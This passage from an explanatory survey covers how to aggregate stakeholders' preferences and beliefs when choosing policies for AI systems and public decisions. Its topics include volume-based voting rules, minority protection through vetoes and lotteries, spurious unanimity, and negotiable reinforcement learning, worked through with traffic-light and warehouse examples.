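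Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison for each person in the training data, and the learning algorithm received only these comparisons and people's group memberships. They then checked the results against other people's ratings. They measured each group's distortion, which is the average rating the group would get from its own best allowed lottery divided by its average rating under the learned lottery. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which learns a single lottery for everyone. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for the worst-served group than not learning at all. Brodkey and colleagues' method could help a chatbot that knows its users, but a city couldn't use it to tailor traffic lights, because drivers at the same junction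 can't be given different lights.

The conclusion about standard training may also change. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a newer paper that Haghtalab co-wrote, "Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Ranking every policy by volume

Alamdari and colleagues instead discard the scale of people's utilities on purpose. They use each stakeholder's reward function only to rank policies. Since they rank all possible policies, nobody has to draw up a shortlist.

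The first step is to describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. For example, a controller might spend 3% of its time in a state with a queue on the main road while showing that road a green light. A stakeholder's average return is then a weighted sum,

J = Σ d(s,a) R(s,a)

where d(s,a) is the share of time spent in state s taking action a, and R(s,a) is the stakeholder's reward for it. The shares must be non-negative and sum to one, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. All of these conditions are linear, so the possible lists of shares form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) / Σ d(s,a′), where the sum covers all actions a′ in that state.

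There are infinitely many policies, so a stakeholder can't count how many she likes less than a given one. Instead, the method measures the share of the polytope's volume that these policies fill. If that share is .7, the policy ranks above 70% of all policies for her. Stretching or shifting her rewards doesn't change this number. Familiar voting rules then have natural versions:

- **Borda** picks the policy with the highest total rank across all stakeholders.
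- **Approval** sets a threshold, such as .9, and picks a policy that ranks at least that high for as many stakeholders as possible. A threshold of 1 gives plurality.
- **Max-quantile** picks the policy whose lowest rank for any stakeholder is as high as possible.

Suppose the city's only options are mixes of A, B and C, so the polytope is a triangle. The max-quantile rule picks D, which ranks above 54% of the triangle for every group. Borda picks a mix of about 41% A and 59% B, which ranks above about 75% of policies for group 1 and 77% for group 2, but only 5% for group 3. Discarding the scale of utilities therefore doesn't guarantee a fair result.

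The ranks also depend on how the engineers describe the system. Suppose they list the action behind A twice under different names. The polytope gains a dimension, and policies that mostly do what A does now make up a larger share of its volume. D's rank falls from 54% to 26% for group 1 and rises to 74% for group 2 and 63% for group 3. Max-quantile then picks a policy that suits group 1 better. Volume-based rules therefore have their own version of the clone problem. They also count policies that nobody would want, because the polytope includes dominated policies.

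### A guaranteed rank for everyone

However many stakeholders there are, and whatever they want, some policy ranks above at least 1/e of all policies, or about 37%, for every one of them. The proof uses the same fact about centres of gravity that led to the 64% majority rule, but applies it to policies instead of voters. Take the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity. For each stakeholder, the policies that are exactly as good form a flat cut through that point. Whichever way the cut runs, each side contains at least

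(d/(d+1))^d

of the volume in d dimensions, which is always more than 1/e. The side with worse policies is therefore at least that large for everyone.

No higher share is possible in general. If there are as many stakeholders as actions and each wants a different action taken all the time, an equal mix is the best compromise and only just reaches the limit. For three stakeholders with nothing else in common, the limit is (2/3)², or 44%.

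The central policy does not depend on what people want, so a much better one may exist. To find it, Alamdari and colleagues try possible values for the lowest rank. For each value, they calculate the return each stakeholder needs and use linear programming, a standard, fast method, to check whether some policy gives everyone that much. They then narrow the search to the highest value that works. Choosing the policy with the highest total return among those that achieve this value ensures that the result is Pareto-optimal in utilities.

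Other rules are harder to compute. Plurality is easy on a shortlist, but when every policy is available, finding the one that is perfect for the most stakeholders is NP-hard. The proof uses a state for each pair of stakeholders who conflict, with one action for each of the two. A policy can then be perfect for a group only if no two of its members conflict, and finding the largest such group is a well-known hard problem. Unless P = NP, no fast general method can even get within a factor of roughly √n of the highest possible number of approvals, where n is the number of stakeholders. Approval is also NP-hard for any threshold above 7/8, but it is easy below 1/e because one policy then satisfies everybody. How hard Borda is to compute is still an open question.

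### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector responsible for five warehouses. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. The inspector can check one warehouse at a time, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Stakeholders lose utility when an incident occurs at a warehouse they care about, and each inspection carries a small penalty.

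In one scenario, each of five stakeholders cared about a different warehouse. In the other, each of ten cared about a random selection of warehouses. The researchers estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten versions of each scenario. To compare stakeholders, they rescaled each stakeholder's returns so that the worst possible policy gave 0 and the best gave 1. The table shows the Gini index, a measure of inequality where lower is better (unlike the generalized Gini function), and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the rescaled returns, where higher is better.

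| Rule | Gini index, five stakeholders | Nash welfare, five stakeholders | Gini index, ten stakeholders | Nash welfare, ten stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest sum) | .44 | .05 | .20 | .57 |
| Egalitarian (worst-off first) | .29 | .22 | .21 | .47 |
| Approval, threshold .8 | .12 | .52 | .14 | .67 |
| Approval, threshold .9 | .08 | .53 | .13 | .67 |
| Borda | .02 | .54 | .10 | .68 |
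| Max-quantile | .02 | .54 | .06 | .65 |

The rank-based rules did far better than the utilitarian and egalitarian ones in the first scenario. With ten stakeholders, max-quantile gave the most equal results but slightly lower Nash welfare than Borda and approval.

The experiment's design puts the sum at a disadvantage. The researchers multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random number, from .25 up to 5 in the first scenario and up to 10 in the second. The utilitarian rule therefore gave some stakeholders many times the influence of others, but the researchers removed those differences of scale before measuring fairness. If the multipliers are arbitrary, this is a good test of what happens when a city adds up utilities it can't compare. But if an incident really hurts one person 20 times as much as another, it was right to protect that person first, as the sum does. For a more even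 comparison, the researchers could have included the sum of the rescaled returns, which also stays the same when a stakeholder's utilities are stretched or shifted.

The results for Borda may also overstate how well the rule performs. To make the calculation manageable, Alamdari and colleagues assumed that the winning policy gives every stakeholder at least the return that is most common among all policies. In the traffic triangle, that return would be 4.6 for each group. The true Borda winner gives group 3 only about 4.1, so the assumption would have excluded it and led to a policy that gives group 3 a higher return.

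## How can minorities be protected, and do lotteries help?

Removing dominated policies doesn't protect a minority, because a policy can be Pareto-optimal and still give the minority nothing. For example, when the city ran a Borda count over all the combinations of actions for three situations, the winner left group 3 with a utility of zero. Majority voting doesn't protect a minority either, because a united bloc with more than half the votes wins every time.

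### Averaging a million moral judgments

Averaging people's preferences might seem gentler than outvoting some of them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people made on the website Moral Machine. The site asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each session presents 13 dilemmas with two outcomes each, such as hitting a wall and killing the passengers or swerving into people who are crossing on a red light.

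The system works in four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate how much weight each person gives to 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing legally.
3. Average everybody's weights.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, pick the outcome that scores highest under the average weights.

The averaging happens in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to consult a million separate models. The last step applies only when the car has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

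In the model, a person's opinion of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters, because plurality, Borda and many other rules would all accept the highest-scoring outcome as a winner. But they apply this theorem to the averaged model, in which every voter is a noisy copy of the same average person. In the traffic example, that average person prefers A, so all these rules would accept A. On the residents' real ballots, plurality elects A but Borda elects B, so the rules give the same result in the model only because averaging has removed the residents' disagreement.

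To test the averaging step, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices with a Borda count over the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. The individual models may still be wrong, since they are based on only about 14 choices per person. In a simulation with 20 voters, even 30 choices per voter were enough to identify the correct winner only 84.3% of the time. The test also doesn't measure how minorities fare. With two outcomes, a Borda count is a majority vote, so close agreement means that the averaged model nearly always picks the majority's choice.

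### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this question in a mathematical model, without using the Moral Machine data. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and all members of a group have the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow of length one, and the system follows the direction of the average arrow. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, the chance that two arrows disagree about a random pair of options is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. When everyone is honest, the minority's share of the disputed cases is therefore

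(angle between the average arrow and the majority's) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

This formula gives the following results:

| Share of all cases that the groups dispute | Disputes won by a 25% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 23% | 39% |
| 50% | 20% | 37% |
| 67% | 16% | 34% |
| 83% | 9% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups' values diverge. Only the direction of the combined arrow counts, and when the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's arrow instead of turning it.

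Strategic reporting removes even this influence. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average arrow matches its own true preferences. So if the two groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Such a stable pair of reports doesn't always exist. For example, with a 40% minority, there is none once the groups dispute more than about 77% of cases. Taking the median weight for each feature would stop the exaggeration, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

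Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate their reports, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Three organised blocs in a city might know both, but few of the 1.3 million visitors to a website would know either. If the population voted on each case separately, the minority in this model would lose every dispute, so averaging is better for the minority until people start to misreport. But winning a fifth of the disputes may help the minority very little if they are the ones it cares about least.

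### Rights and Sen's paradox

Another way to protect a minority is to exclude some decisions from majority control. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that even modest rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose at least two people each have the right to settle one choice between two options, such as the colour of their own bedroom walls. Then no rule can respect these rights, follow every unanimous preference and avoid cycles, whatever people's preferences are.

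For example, suppose an AI system moderates two online communities, each with a content filter that can be open or closed. Each community gains 1 if its own filter is open and 2 if the other's is closed.

| Community 1's filter | Community 2's filter | Utility to community 1 | Utility to community 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 1 | 1 |
| Open | Closed | 3 | 0 |
| Closed | Open | 0 | 3 |
| Closed | Closed | 2 | 2 |

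If each community controls its own filter, both open theirs, because opening adds 1 to a community's own payoff whatever the other does. Each then gets 1, but each would get 2 if both filters were closed.

Rights and unanimity together produce a cycle. Under community 1's right, "both open" ranks above "only community 2 open", since the two differ only in community 1's filter. Under community 2's right, "only community 2 open" ranks above "both closed". But both communities prefer "both closed" to "both open".

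If the engineers compute the Pareto front from the communities' utilities, they remove "both open", because "both closed" dominates it. Each of the three remaining policies overrides at least one community's decision about its own filter. The ballot therefore omits the only policy that respects both communities' rights, and the voters may not learn that it was possible.

There are several standard replies to Sen's paradox:

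- **Discount meddling.** Sen argued that even a unanimous preference shouldn't always prevail if it depends on people's wishes about other people's private affairs. If each community's utility counts only its own filter, "both open" is best for both. This reply works if the 2 points come from disapproval of what the other community reads. If they come from harassment that spreads from one community to the other, the filters were never a private matter.
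- **Let people trade their rights.** In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed that people may waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. The communities could agree to close both filters, but somebody would have to enforce the agreement, because each community gains 1 by reopening its filter.
- **Treat rights as limits on the options.** Robert Nozick argued, also in 1974, that rights don't rank outcomes but restrict what a group may choose. Here they leave only "both open", so there is nothing to vote on and both communities forgo a point.

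Engineers who accept Nozick's reply have to exclude policies that violate the rights before they remove dominated policies. If they exclude them afterwards, they may already have removed the policies that respect the rights.

A badly chosen right can also hurt the people it is meant to help, because a minimum score on an objective doesn't guarantee anybody a minimum utility. Suppose the city guarantees a safety score of at least 3, mainly to protect group 3, which cares most about safety. This rules out A, which scores 1. If only B and C remain, B wins by 75 to 25, and group 3's utility is 3.8 instead of the 4.6 it would have had under A. B is safer than A but much slower, and group 3 cares about speed too.

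### A veto in proportion to numbers

A veto lets people strike out whatever they find unacceptable, for any reason, whereas a right has to specify its subject in advance. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed that each voter suggest one option, the status quo be added to the list, and the voters then take turns striking out one option each. If the city is running D and the groups suggest A, B and C, group 1 strikes out C, group 2 strikes out A and group 3 strikes out B. D survives whatever order they go in. Nobody gets their worst option, but a group of 25 has as much power as a group of 40.

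Hervé Moulin adapted the idea in 1981 to groups of any size. As *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) summarises it, a given share of the voters should be able to veto the same share of the options. With m options and n voters, a group of k voters can veto

v = ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. To veto one of three policies, a group therefore needs more than a third of the voters. A group blocks a policy if there is a set of other policies that all its members prefer to it, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The proportional veto core consists of the policies that no group can block.

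In the traffic example, a single policy remains in the core for each of these shortlists, where A′ is the near-copy of A:

| Shortlist | Policies that somebody can block | Core |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A (group 2), C (group 1) | B |
| A, B, C, D | A (group 2), B (groups 1 and 3 together), C (group 1) | D |
| A, A′, B, C | A′ (group 2), B (groups 1 and 3 together), C (group 1) | A |

With three policies, group 3 is too small to veto anything and gets B, the policy it likes least. When the list includes D, groups 1 and 3 have two vetoes between them. Both prefer A and D to B, so they can veto B and C. In the last row, group 2 has only one veto, so it can't block both A and A′. Whoever draws up the list can therefore use up a minority's vetoes by adding near-copies of a policy it dislikes.

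Moulin proved that the core is never empty. In the argument for the shortlist of A, B and C, each policy starts with 100 tokens. Each resident in turn removes 2.99 tokens, always from the policy she likes least among those that still have some. The residents remove 299 of the 300 tokens, so at least one policy has some left. Group 1 removes all of C's tokens and 19.6 of B's, group 2 removes all of A's and 4.65 of B's, and group 3 removes 74.75 of B's, so only B remains, with one token.

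No group can block the survivor, B. Suppose all members of a group prefer every policy in some set to B. B always had tokens left, and these members would have taken those before any from the set, so they used their whole allowance on policies outside the set, which include B, without exhausting those policies. But v counts only the policies that a group's allowance is large enough to exhaust, so the group has too few vetoes to block B. The same argument works for any number of policies and voters if the allowance is close enough to the full share.

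When several policies are in the core, the order in which people remove tokens can decide which one survives. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives a version of the procedure in which everybody removes tokens at the same time, as well as a fast way to compute the core. It also shows that with many voters whose rankings are random, the core contains about half the options on average. The city may therefore still need a voting rule to choose among them.

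Alamdari and colleagues extend the core to all of a system's possible policies by measuring the volume of sets of policies instead of counting options. A group with 40% of the stakeholders can block a policy if all its members prefer the policies in more than 60% of the volume to it. With a small tolerance in the definition, this core is also never empty. To find a policy in it, the n stakeholders take turns removing the policies they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the total volume.

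If the city can choose any mix of A, B and C, this version protects D, even though groups 1 and 2 can outvote it with the mix that returns (5,6,4). To block D, these two groups would need to agree that more than 25% of all mixes, by volume, are better, and they agree on only about 12%. A, B and C are all outside the core, because each is the worst of all the mixes for some group, and even group 3 can now veto 25% of them.

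Protecting minorities in this way can deny a majority its first choice. Ianovski and Kondratev describe 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The core contains only b, although 60 people prefer a. If the options are meeting times, b is the obvious choice, because presumably most people can attend. But a has a strong case if the options are candidates for president, because 60% of the public would keep opposing b. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) reports applications to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, where a bitterly opposed minority can matter more than a lukewarm majority. It also proposes a family of cores between the proportional one and one based on plurality, so a city can choose how much majority power to give up.

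### Drawing lots

A lottery gives a minority some chance of getting its way without letting it block anything. With A, B and C on the list, the city could use a maximal lottery or the random ballot, which also gives voters no reason to lie about their preferences.

The maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average, picks A with 50% probability, B with 20% and C with 30%. These probabilities come from the margins of the head-to-head votes, where A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. In a cycle of three, each policy's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A, for example, only breaks even against this lottery, because it has a 20% chance of facing B, which it beats by 30 votes, and a 30% chance of facing C, which beats it by 20.

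| Method | A | B | C | Expected utility, group 1 | Expected utility, group 2 | Expected utility, group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | 5.36 | 4.60 | 5.04 |
| Random ballot | 40% | 35% | 25% | 5.20 | 4.98 | 4.82 |

Both lotteries give every group an expected utility of at least 4.6, whereas each of the three policies alone gives some group 3.8. The random ballot is more even here because it gives each group's favourite a chance equal to the group's share of residents. The maximal lottery gives group 2's favourite only a 20% chance, although 35% of residents rank it first.

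The maximal lottery protects minorities much less when there is no cycle, because it then chooses the Condorcet winner with certainty. That is good for everyone when D is on the list. But if 60% of residents form a united bloc, their favourite always wins and the other 40% have no chance, whereas the random ballot would give them a 40% chance. Feffer and colleagues point out that the random ballot would also give the minority in their model exactly its proportional share of the disputes.

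Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend maximal lotteries for training language models. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to name a favourite colour. One copy used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the other used a method designed to approximate a maximal lottery. Each of the three experiments used 2,048 artificial comparisons drawn from an imaginary population:

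| Population | Standard training | Maximal lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Two fifths rank red, green, blue; three fifths rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | One arbitrary colour (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

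Standard training behaves like the Borda count, so removing green changes its answer. The experiments confirm that the mathematics applies to a real model, but only for one-word answers and preferences the researchers invented.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the first result as a failure of standard training because a majority prefers blue, but the minority is better off with red. Red is everybody's first or second choice, while two fifths of the population rank blue last. A group that size can veto one of the three colours, so it can block blue. Everyone prefers red to green, so the proportional veto core contains only red. Which method "fails" depends on whether the aim is to follow majorities or to spare minorities their worst option.

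### After the draw

A lottery can be fair before the draw but very unfair afterwards if the city draws only once and keeps the result for years. Drawing again each year reduces the problem, but under the random ballot there is still about a 6% chance that ten yearly draws never select C. A fixed timetable, with A running 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, gives each group the same utility it would expect from the lottery, without depending on luck.

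Taking turns works for traffic lights because the city can easily switch between policies. It works less well where one period's policy limits what is possible in the next. A reservoir's operator can't alternate each month between saving water for farmers and holding a steady level for people on the shore, since water released in spring isn't available in the dry season. Taking turns is impossible for one-time decisions, such as where to store nuclear waste. Even with traffic lights, frequent changes may confuse people who have learned how long they have to cross.

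A lottery also makes it harder to hold anybody responsible. If a child is hurt at a crossing while the lights run A, officials who chose A have to explain why they accepted its low safety score, but officials who drew it by lot can only defend using a lottery and must prove that nobody rigged the draw. Feffer and colleagues cite similar doubts from earlier work. Richard Zeckhauser wrote in 1973 that one person's preferences may be a poor basis for "momentous social decisions", and Conitzer and others noted in 2015 that people may trust their colleagues' judgment more than that of a random member of the population.

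These objections are weaker when the shortlist contains only policies the officials are willing to defend, because the draw then can't produce an outrageous result. But deciding which policies are defensible gives the officials back some of the control the lottery was supposed to take from them.

### Giving each group its own policy

The groups share the same junctions, so the city can't give each group its own traffic lights. If it could, everyone would have a utility of 6.6 and there would be no minority to protect. If the groups lived in different districts, each district could have its own policy. But residents in a local minority would still be outvoted, and fast lights in one district could send more cars into the next.

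These side effects matter more the larger they are relative to the benefit of local control. Suppose, as with the content filters, that each community gains g if its own filter is open and s if the other community's filter is closed. If each controls its own filter, both open them and each gets g, whereas each would get s if both filters were closed. Separate control is therefore Pareto-optimal when g is larger than s. When s is larger, as in the example (g = 1, s = 2), both communities would be better off with both filters closed.

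Self-driving cars raise the same problem. If each owner could choose the car's priorities, no owner would have to accept the average of everyone's opinions. But an owner who tells the car to save its passengers at any cost shifts the danger to pedestrians, who had no say in the setting. Separate policies for each country are easier to defend, because most of the people a car might hit would live under the same rules as its owner. There is some evidence that countries would choose differently. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Pugnetti and Schläpfer in which Swiss residents' preferences about such accidents differed from those of people elsewhere.

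## What if stakeholders disagree about what the policies will do?

So far the residents have disagreed only about how much speed, quiet and safety matter. They may well also disagree about how much of each a policy would deliver. Suppose there are two groups, and each gets a utility of 5 under the present lights. The effect of a new policy depends on whether a planned bypass opens next year. Group 1 puts the chance of that at 90% and group 2 at 10%.

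| | If the bypass opens | If it doesn't | What the group itself expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Both groups expect 9 and vote for the change. But the total stays at 10 whatever happens, and one group is certain to get nothing.

If the city judges policies by what each group expects, the new policy dominates the present one, so the present one is dropped from the shortlist before anybody votes. If the groups shared a forecast, neither policy would dominate the other, because with a probability p that the bypass opens, the groups would expect 10p and 10(1 − p), which can't both be above 5. Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on whose forecasts the city uses.

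### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term spurious unanimity for agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs. In his example, a poor country could get a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect the old way of life to survive, with a little more convenience. Mongin thinks an international organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should not treat their agreement as a reason to do so.

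His argument rests on three claims about a social observer, here the city. First, the observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another. Second, a bare preference is not such a reason, since it may express only a taste or overlook some of the consequences. Third, the observer may take reasons only from people's preferences and the reasons behind them. When those reasons contradict each other, the observer has no way to decide between them. The agreement therefore can't justify building the bridge, although building it may still be the right choice.

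Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose one policy leads to outcome c if an event happens and c′ if it doesn't, and a second policy does the reverse. A person's expected gain from choosing the first policy is

(P(event) − P(no event)) × (U(c) − U(c′))

If two people disagree about which outcome is better and also about whether the event is more likely than not, each bracket has a different sign for one person than for the other, so their products have the same sign. Mongin shows that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people's beliefs differ at all and they have opposite preferences between even one pair of outcomes, there are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity.

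Mongin extends the argument to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. Cynics want the bridge because it will destroy the old ways, and accept that it will also make the poor better off. Sentimentalists want to help the poor, and accept losing the old ways. This version seems to prove too much, because it would also count against most political compromises, in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. The case against unanimity is stronger when beliefs conflict, because the bypass can't be both 90% and 10% likely to open, whereas two people can like different things without either being wrong.

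Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a government should carry out whatever its citizens unanimously decide. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for that idea but doesn't refute it. On this view, residents may be entitled to vote for the bypass gamble, but engineers can't use that right to justify deleting the present policy from the shortlist as "dominated", because nobody has voted yet.

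### Why the city can't combine beliefs and values separately

The city might instead work out its own forecast from everybody's forecasts and its own utility function from everybody's utilities, and then run the policy with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered procedures of this kind that meet three conditions:

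- The group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs, and its values only on individual values.
- The method for combining beliefs respects unanimity.
- The whole procedure guarantees a Pareto-optimal result.

They proved that the beliefs must then come from a dictator. Mongin published a related theorem in 1995 for a society that follows Savage's axioms, as its members do. If that society also respects every unanimous strict preference, it must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. No such society is possible under the stronger Pareto condition, which also covers indifference. The theorem requires some technical conditions, roughly that people differ in both beliefs and tastes.

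An extreme version of the bypass example shows where the dictator comes from. Suppose the present lights give each group 8.9. Both still expect 9 from the new policy, so the Pareto condition demands the change, although it would cut the total from 17.8 to 10. If the city puts weight w on group 1 and thinks the bypass will open with probability p, it values the new policy at

10 × (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p))

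If p lies between the two groups' forecasts, this exceeds 8.9 only when w is above .98 and p is above .89, or when w is below .02 and p is below .11. So the city has to adopt one group's priorities and forecast almost exactly. An even compromise on both would value the new policy at 5.

Mongin reports that most writers respond by giving up the Pareto condition and keeping the requirement that society be rational.

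### Weaker forms of the Pareto condition

The condition need not be dropped entirely. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each must believe his chance of winning is above five in six. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude that society shouldn't use this agreement to justify the duel, though there may be other grounds for allowing it.

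Their restricted condition applies only when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is under the options being compared. If everyone is then indifferent between two options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities. So averaging is possible after all. With equal weights, the city would give the bypass a 50% probability and keep the lights that give each group 8.9. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights are fair or even positive, so ruling out a dictator requires further conditions.

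This restriction also rules out some agreements that seem sound. Suppose group 1 thinks the bypass is 90% likely to open and group 2 thinks it is 40% likely. Another policy would give them 7 and 8 respectively if the bypass opens, but 3 and 4 if it doesn't. They expect 6.6 and 5.6, so both prefer it to the present 5. Their agreement doesn't depend on their different estimates, because both would still expect to gain if they shared group 1's estimate of 90%.

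Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept agreements like this one in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Their test requires that everyone affected prefers the change, and that there is at least one set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody actually holds those probabilities. They also mention a stricter proposal by Gayer, under which each person must gain according to everyone's beliefs.

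| When a unanimous preference counts | The bypass gamble | The second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always (ordinary Pareto) | Counts | Counts |
| When people agree on the probability of each outcome | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| When one shared probability would make everybody gain | Doesn't count | Counts |
| When everybody gains under each person's probabilities | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

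Once both groups have said they want a policy, the city can apply the no-betting test without knowing their forecasts. It needs only each group's utility in each event, and stretching one group's utility scale doesn't change the result. An equivalent test requires that, however we weight the people affected, their weighted total utility rises in at least one event. The bypass gamble fails with equal weights because the total stays at 10. But the test can only reject changes, and it doesn't rank the policies that remain.

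Even real agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, but it can also happen with roads. Suppose a policy fails only if exactly one of two side roads closes. Closures are rare, and each neighbourhood knows only whether its own road will close. If both roads are about to close, each neighbourhood expects the other road to stay open and the policy to fail. A city that hears both forecasts should infer that both roads will close and the policy will succeed. The neighbourhoods would infer the same if they heard each other's forecasts. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the restricted condition of 2004, which can require society to follow a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information.

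If the city averages forecasts, the result can depend on whether it does so before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose one group gives the bypass a 90% chance of opening and another gives it 50%, and then a report appears that is three times as likely if the bypass will open as if it won't. If the city averages first, the report moves its forecast from 70% to 87.5%. If each group updates first, the average is 85.7%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that, given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, a group can avoid such conflicts only by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically. For a yes-or-no event, equal geometric weights mean taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 9 and 1, so the mean is 3, or 75%, and the report raises this to 90% whether the city averages before or after updating. The city could also keep several forecasts.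 In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society uses a set of beliefs, each a weighted average of individual beliefs.

### Giving priority to the better forecaster

All these proposals weaken the Pareto condition. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps it and derives from it how a machine must act when its principals, the people or organisations it acts for, have different beliefs.

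When the principals share their beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi says that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. When their beliefs differ, a policy that is Pareto-optimal by their own forecasts must choose, at every step, the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

Here w₁ is group 1's starting weight, and P₁ is the probability group 1's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁ is the total utility group 1 would expect from the action after those observations. w₂, P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for group 2. The working weights are therefore w₁P₁ and w₂P₂, and priority shifts to whichever group predicted the observations better.

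In the proof, the machine can randomise between policies, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁ times the utility group 1 expects plus w₂ times the utility group 2 expects. A machine serving a single master would maximise the same sum if it believed that a coin toss had picked group 1 with probability w₁ or group 2 with probability w₂, and that the chosen group's beliefs are true and its utility is the one that counts. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed, so the weights are updated by Bayes' rule.

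In a version of the traffic example with only groups 1 and 2, the two groups start with equal weights. Each week, a sensor counts traffic on a distant ring road that has no effect on the lights. Group 1 puts the probability of a heavy count at 60% every week, and group 2 at 30%. A heavy count doubles the ratio of group 1's weight to group 2's, and a light count multiplies that ratio by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

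| Latest count | Group 1's share of the weight | Group 2's share | Best of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | .50 | .50 | B |
| Heavy | .67 | .33 | A |
| Heavy | .80 | .20 | A |
| Light | .70 | .30 | A |
| Heavy | .82 | .18 | A |

One heavy count is enough to replace group 2's favourite lights with group 1's, although the lights work exactly as they did before.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that fixed weights can't replace this shift. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a value of 27. Any robot with fixed weights leaves at least one of them expecting less. But this bet produces a total value of only 30, while halving the cake produces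 40, so the Pareto improvement is a case of spurious unanimity and fails the no-betting test.

### Would stakeholders accept this?

Critch argues that the principals have to agree to shifting priorities, or they will pass up improvements they all want. This argument holds while they are negotiating, but it is much less persuasive after the observations come in. Group 2 might accept that the city should now trust group 1's traffic forecasts. It is harder to see why group 2 should lose its say over noise at night because it was wrong about the ring road.

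A stakeholder who assigns zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence over a Pareto-optimal policy. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell simulated an agent that moves across a grid for two principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of moves slip. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. In a world with slips, the agent's first move slipped. The first principal had thought that impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

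Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each point. For the second principal, the estimate stayed high until the agent turned and then fell sharply. For the first principal, it collapsed after the first slip. The researchers recognise that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment involved no people, so it could not measure how many would end it.

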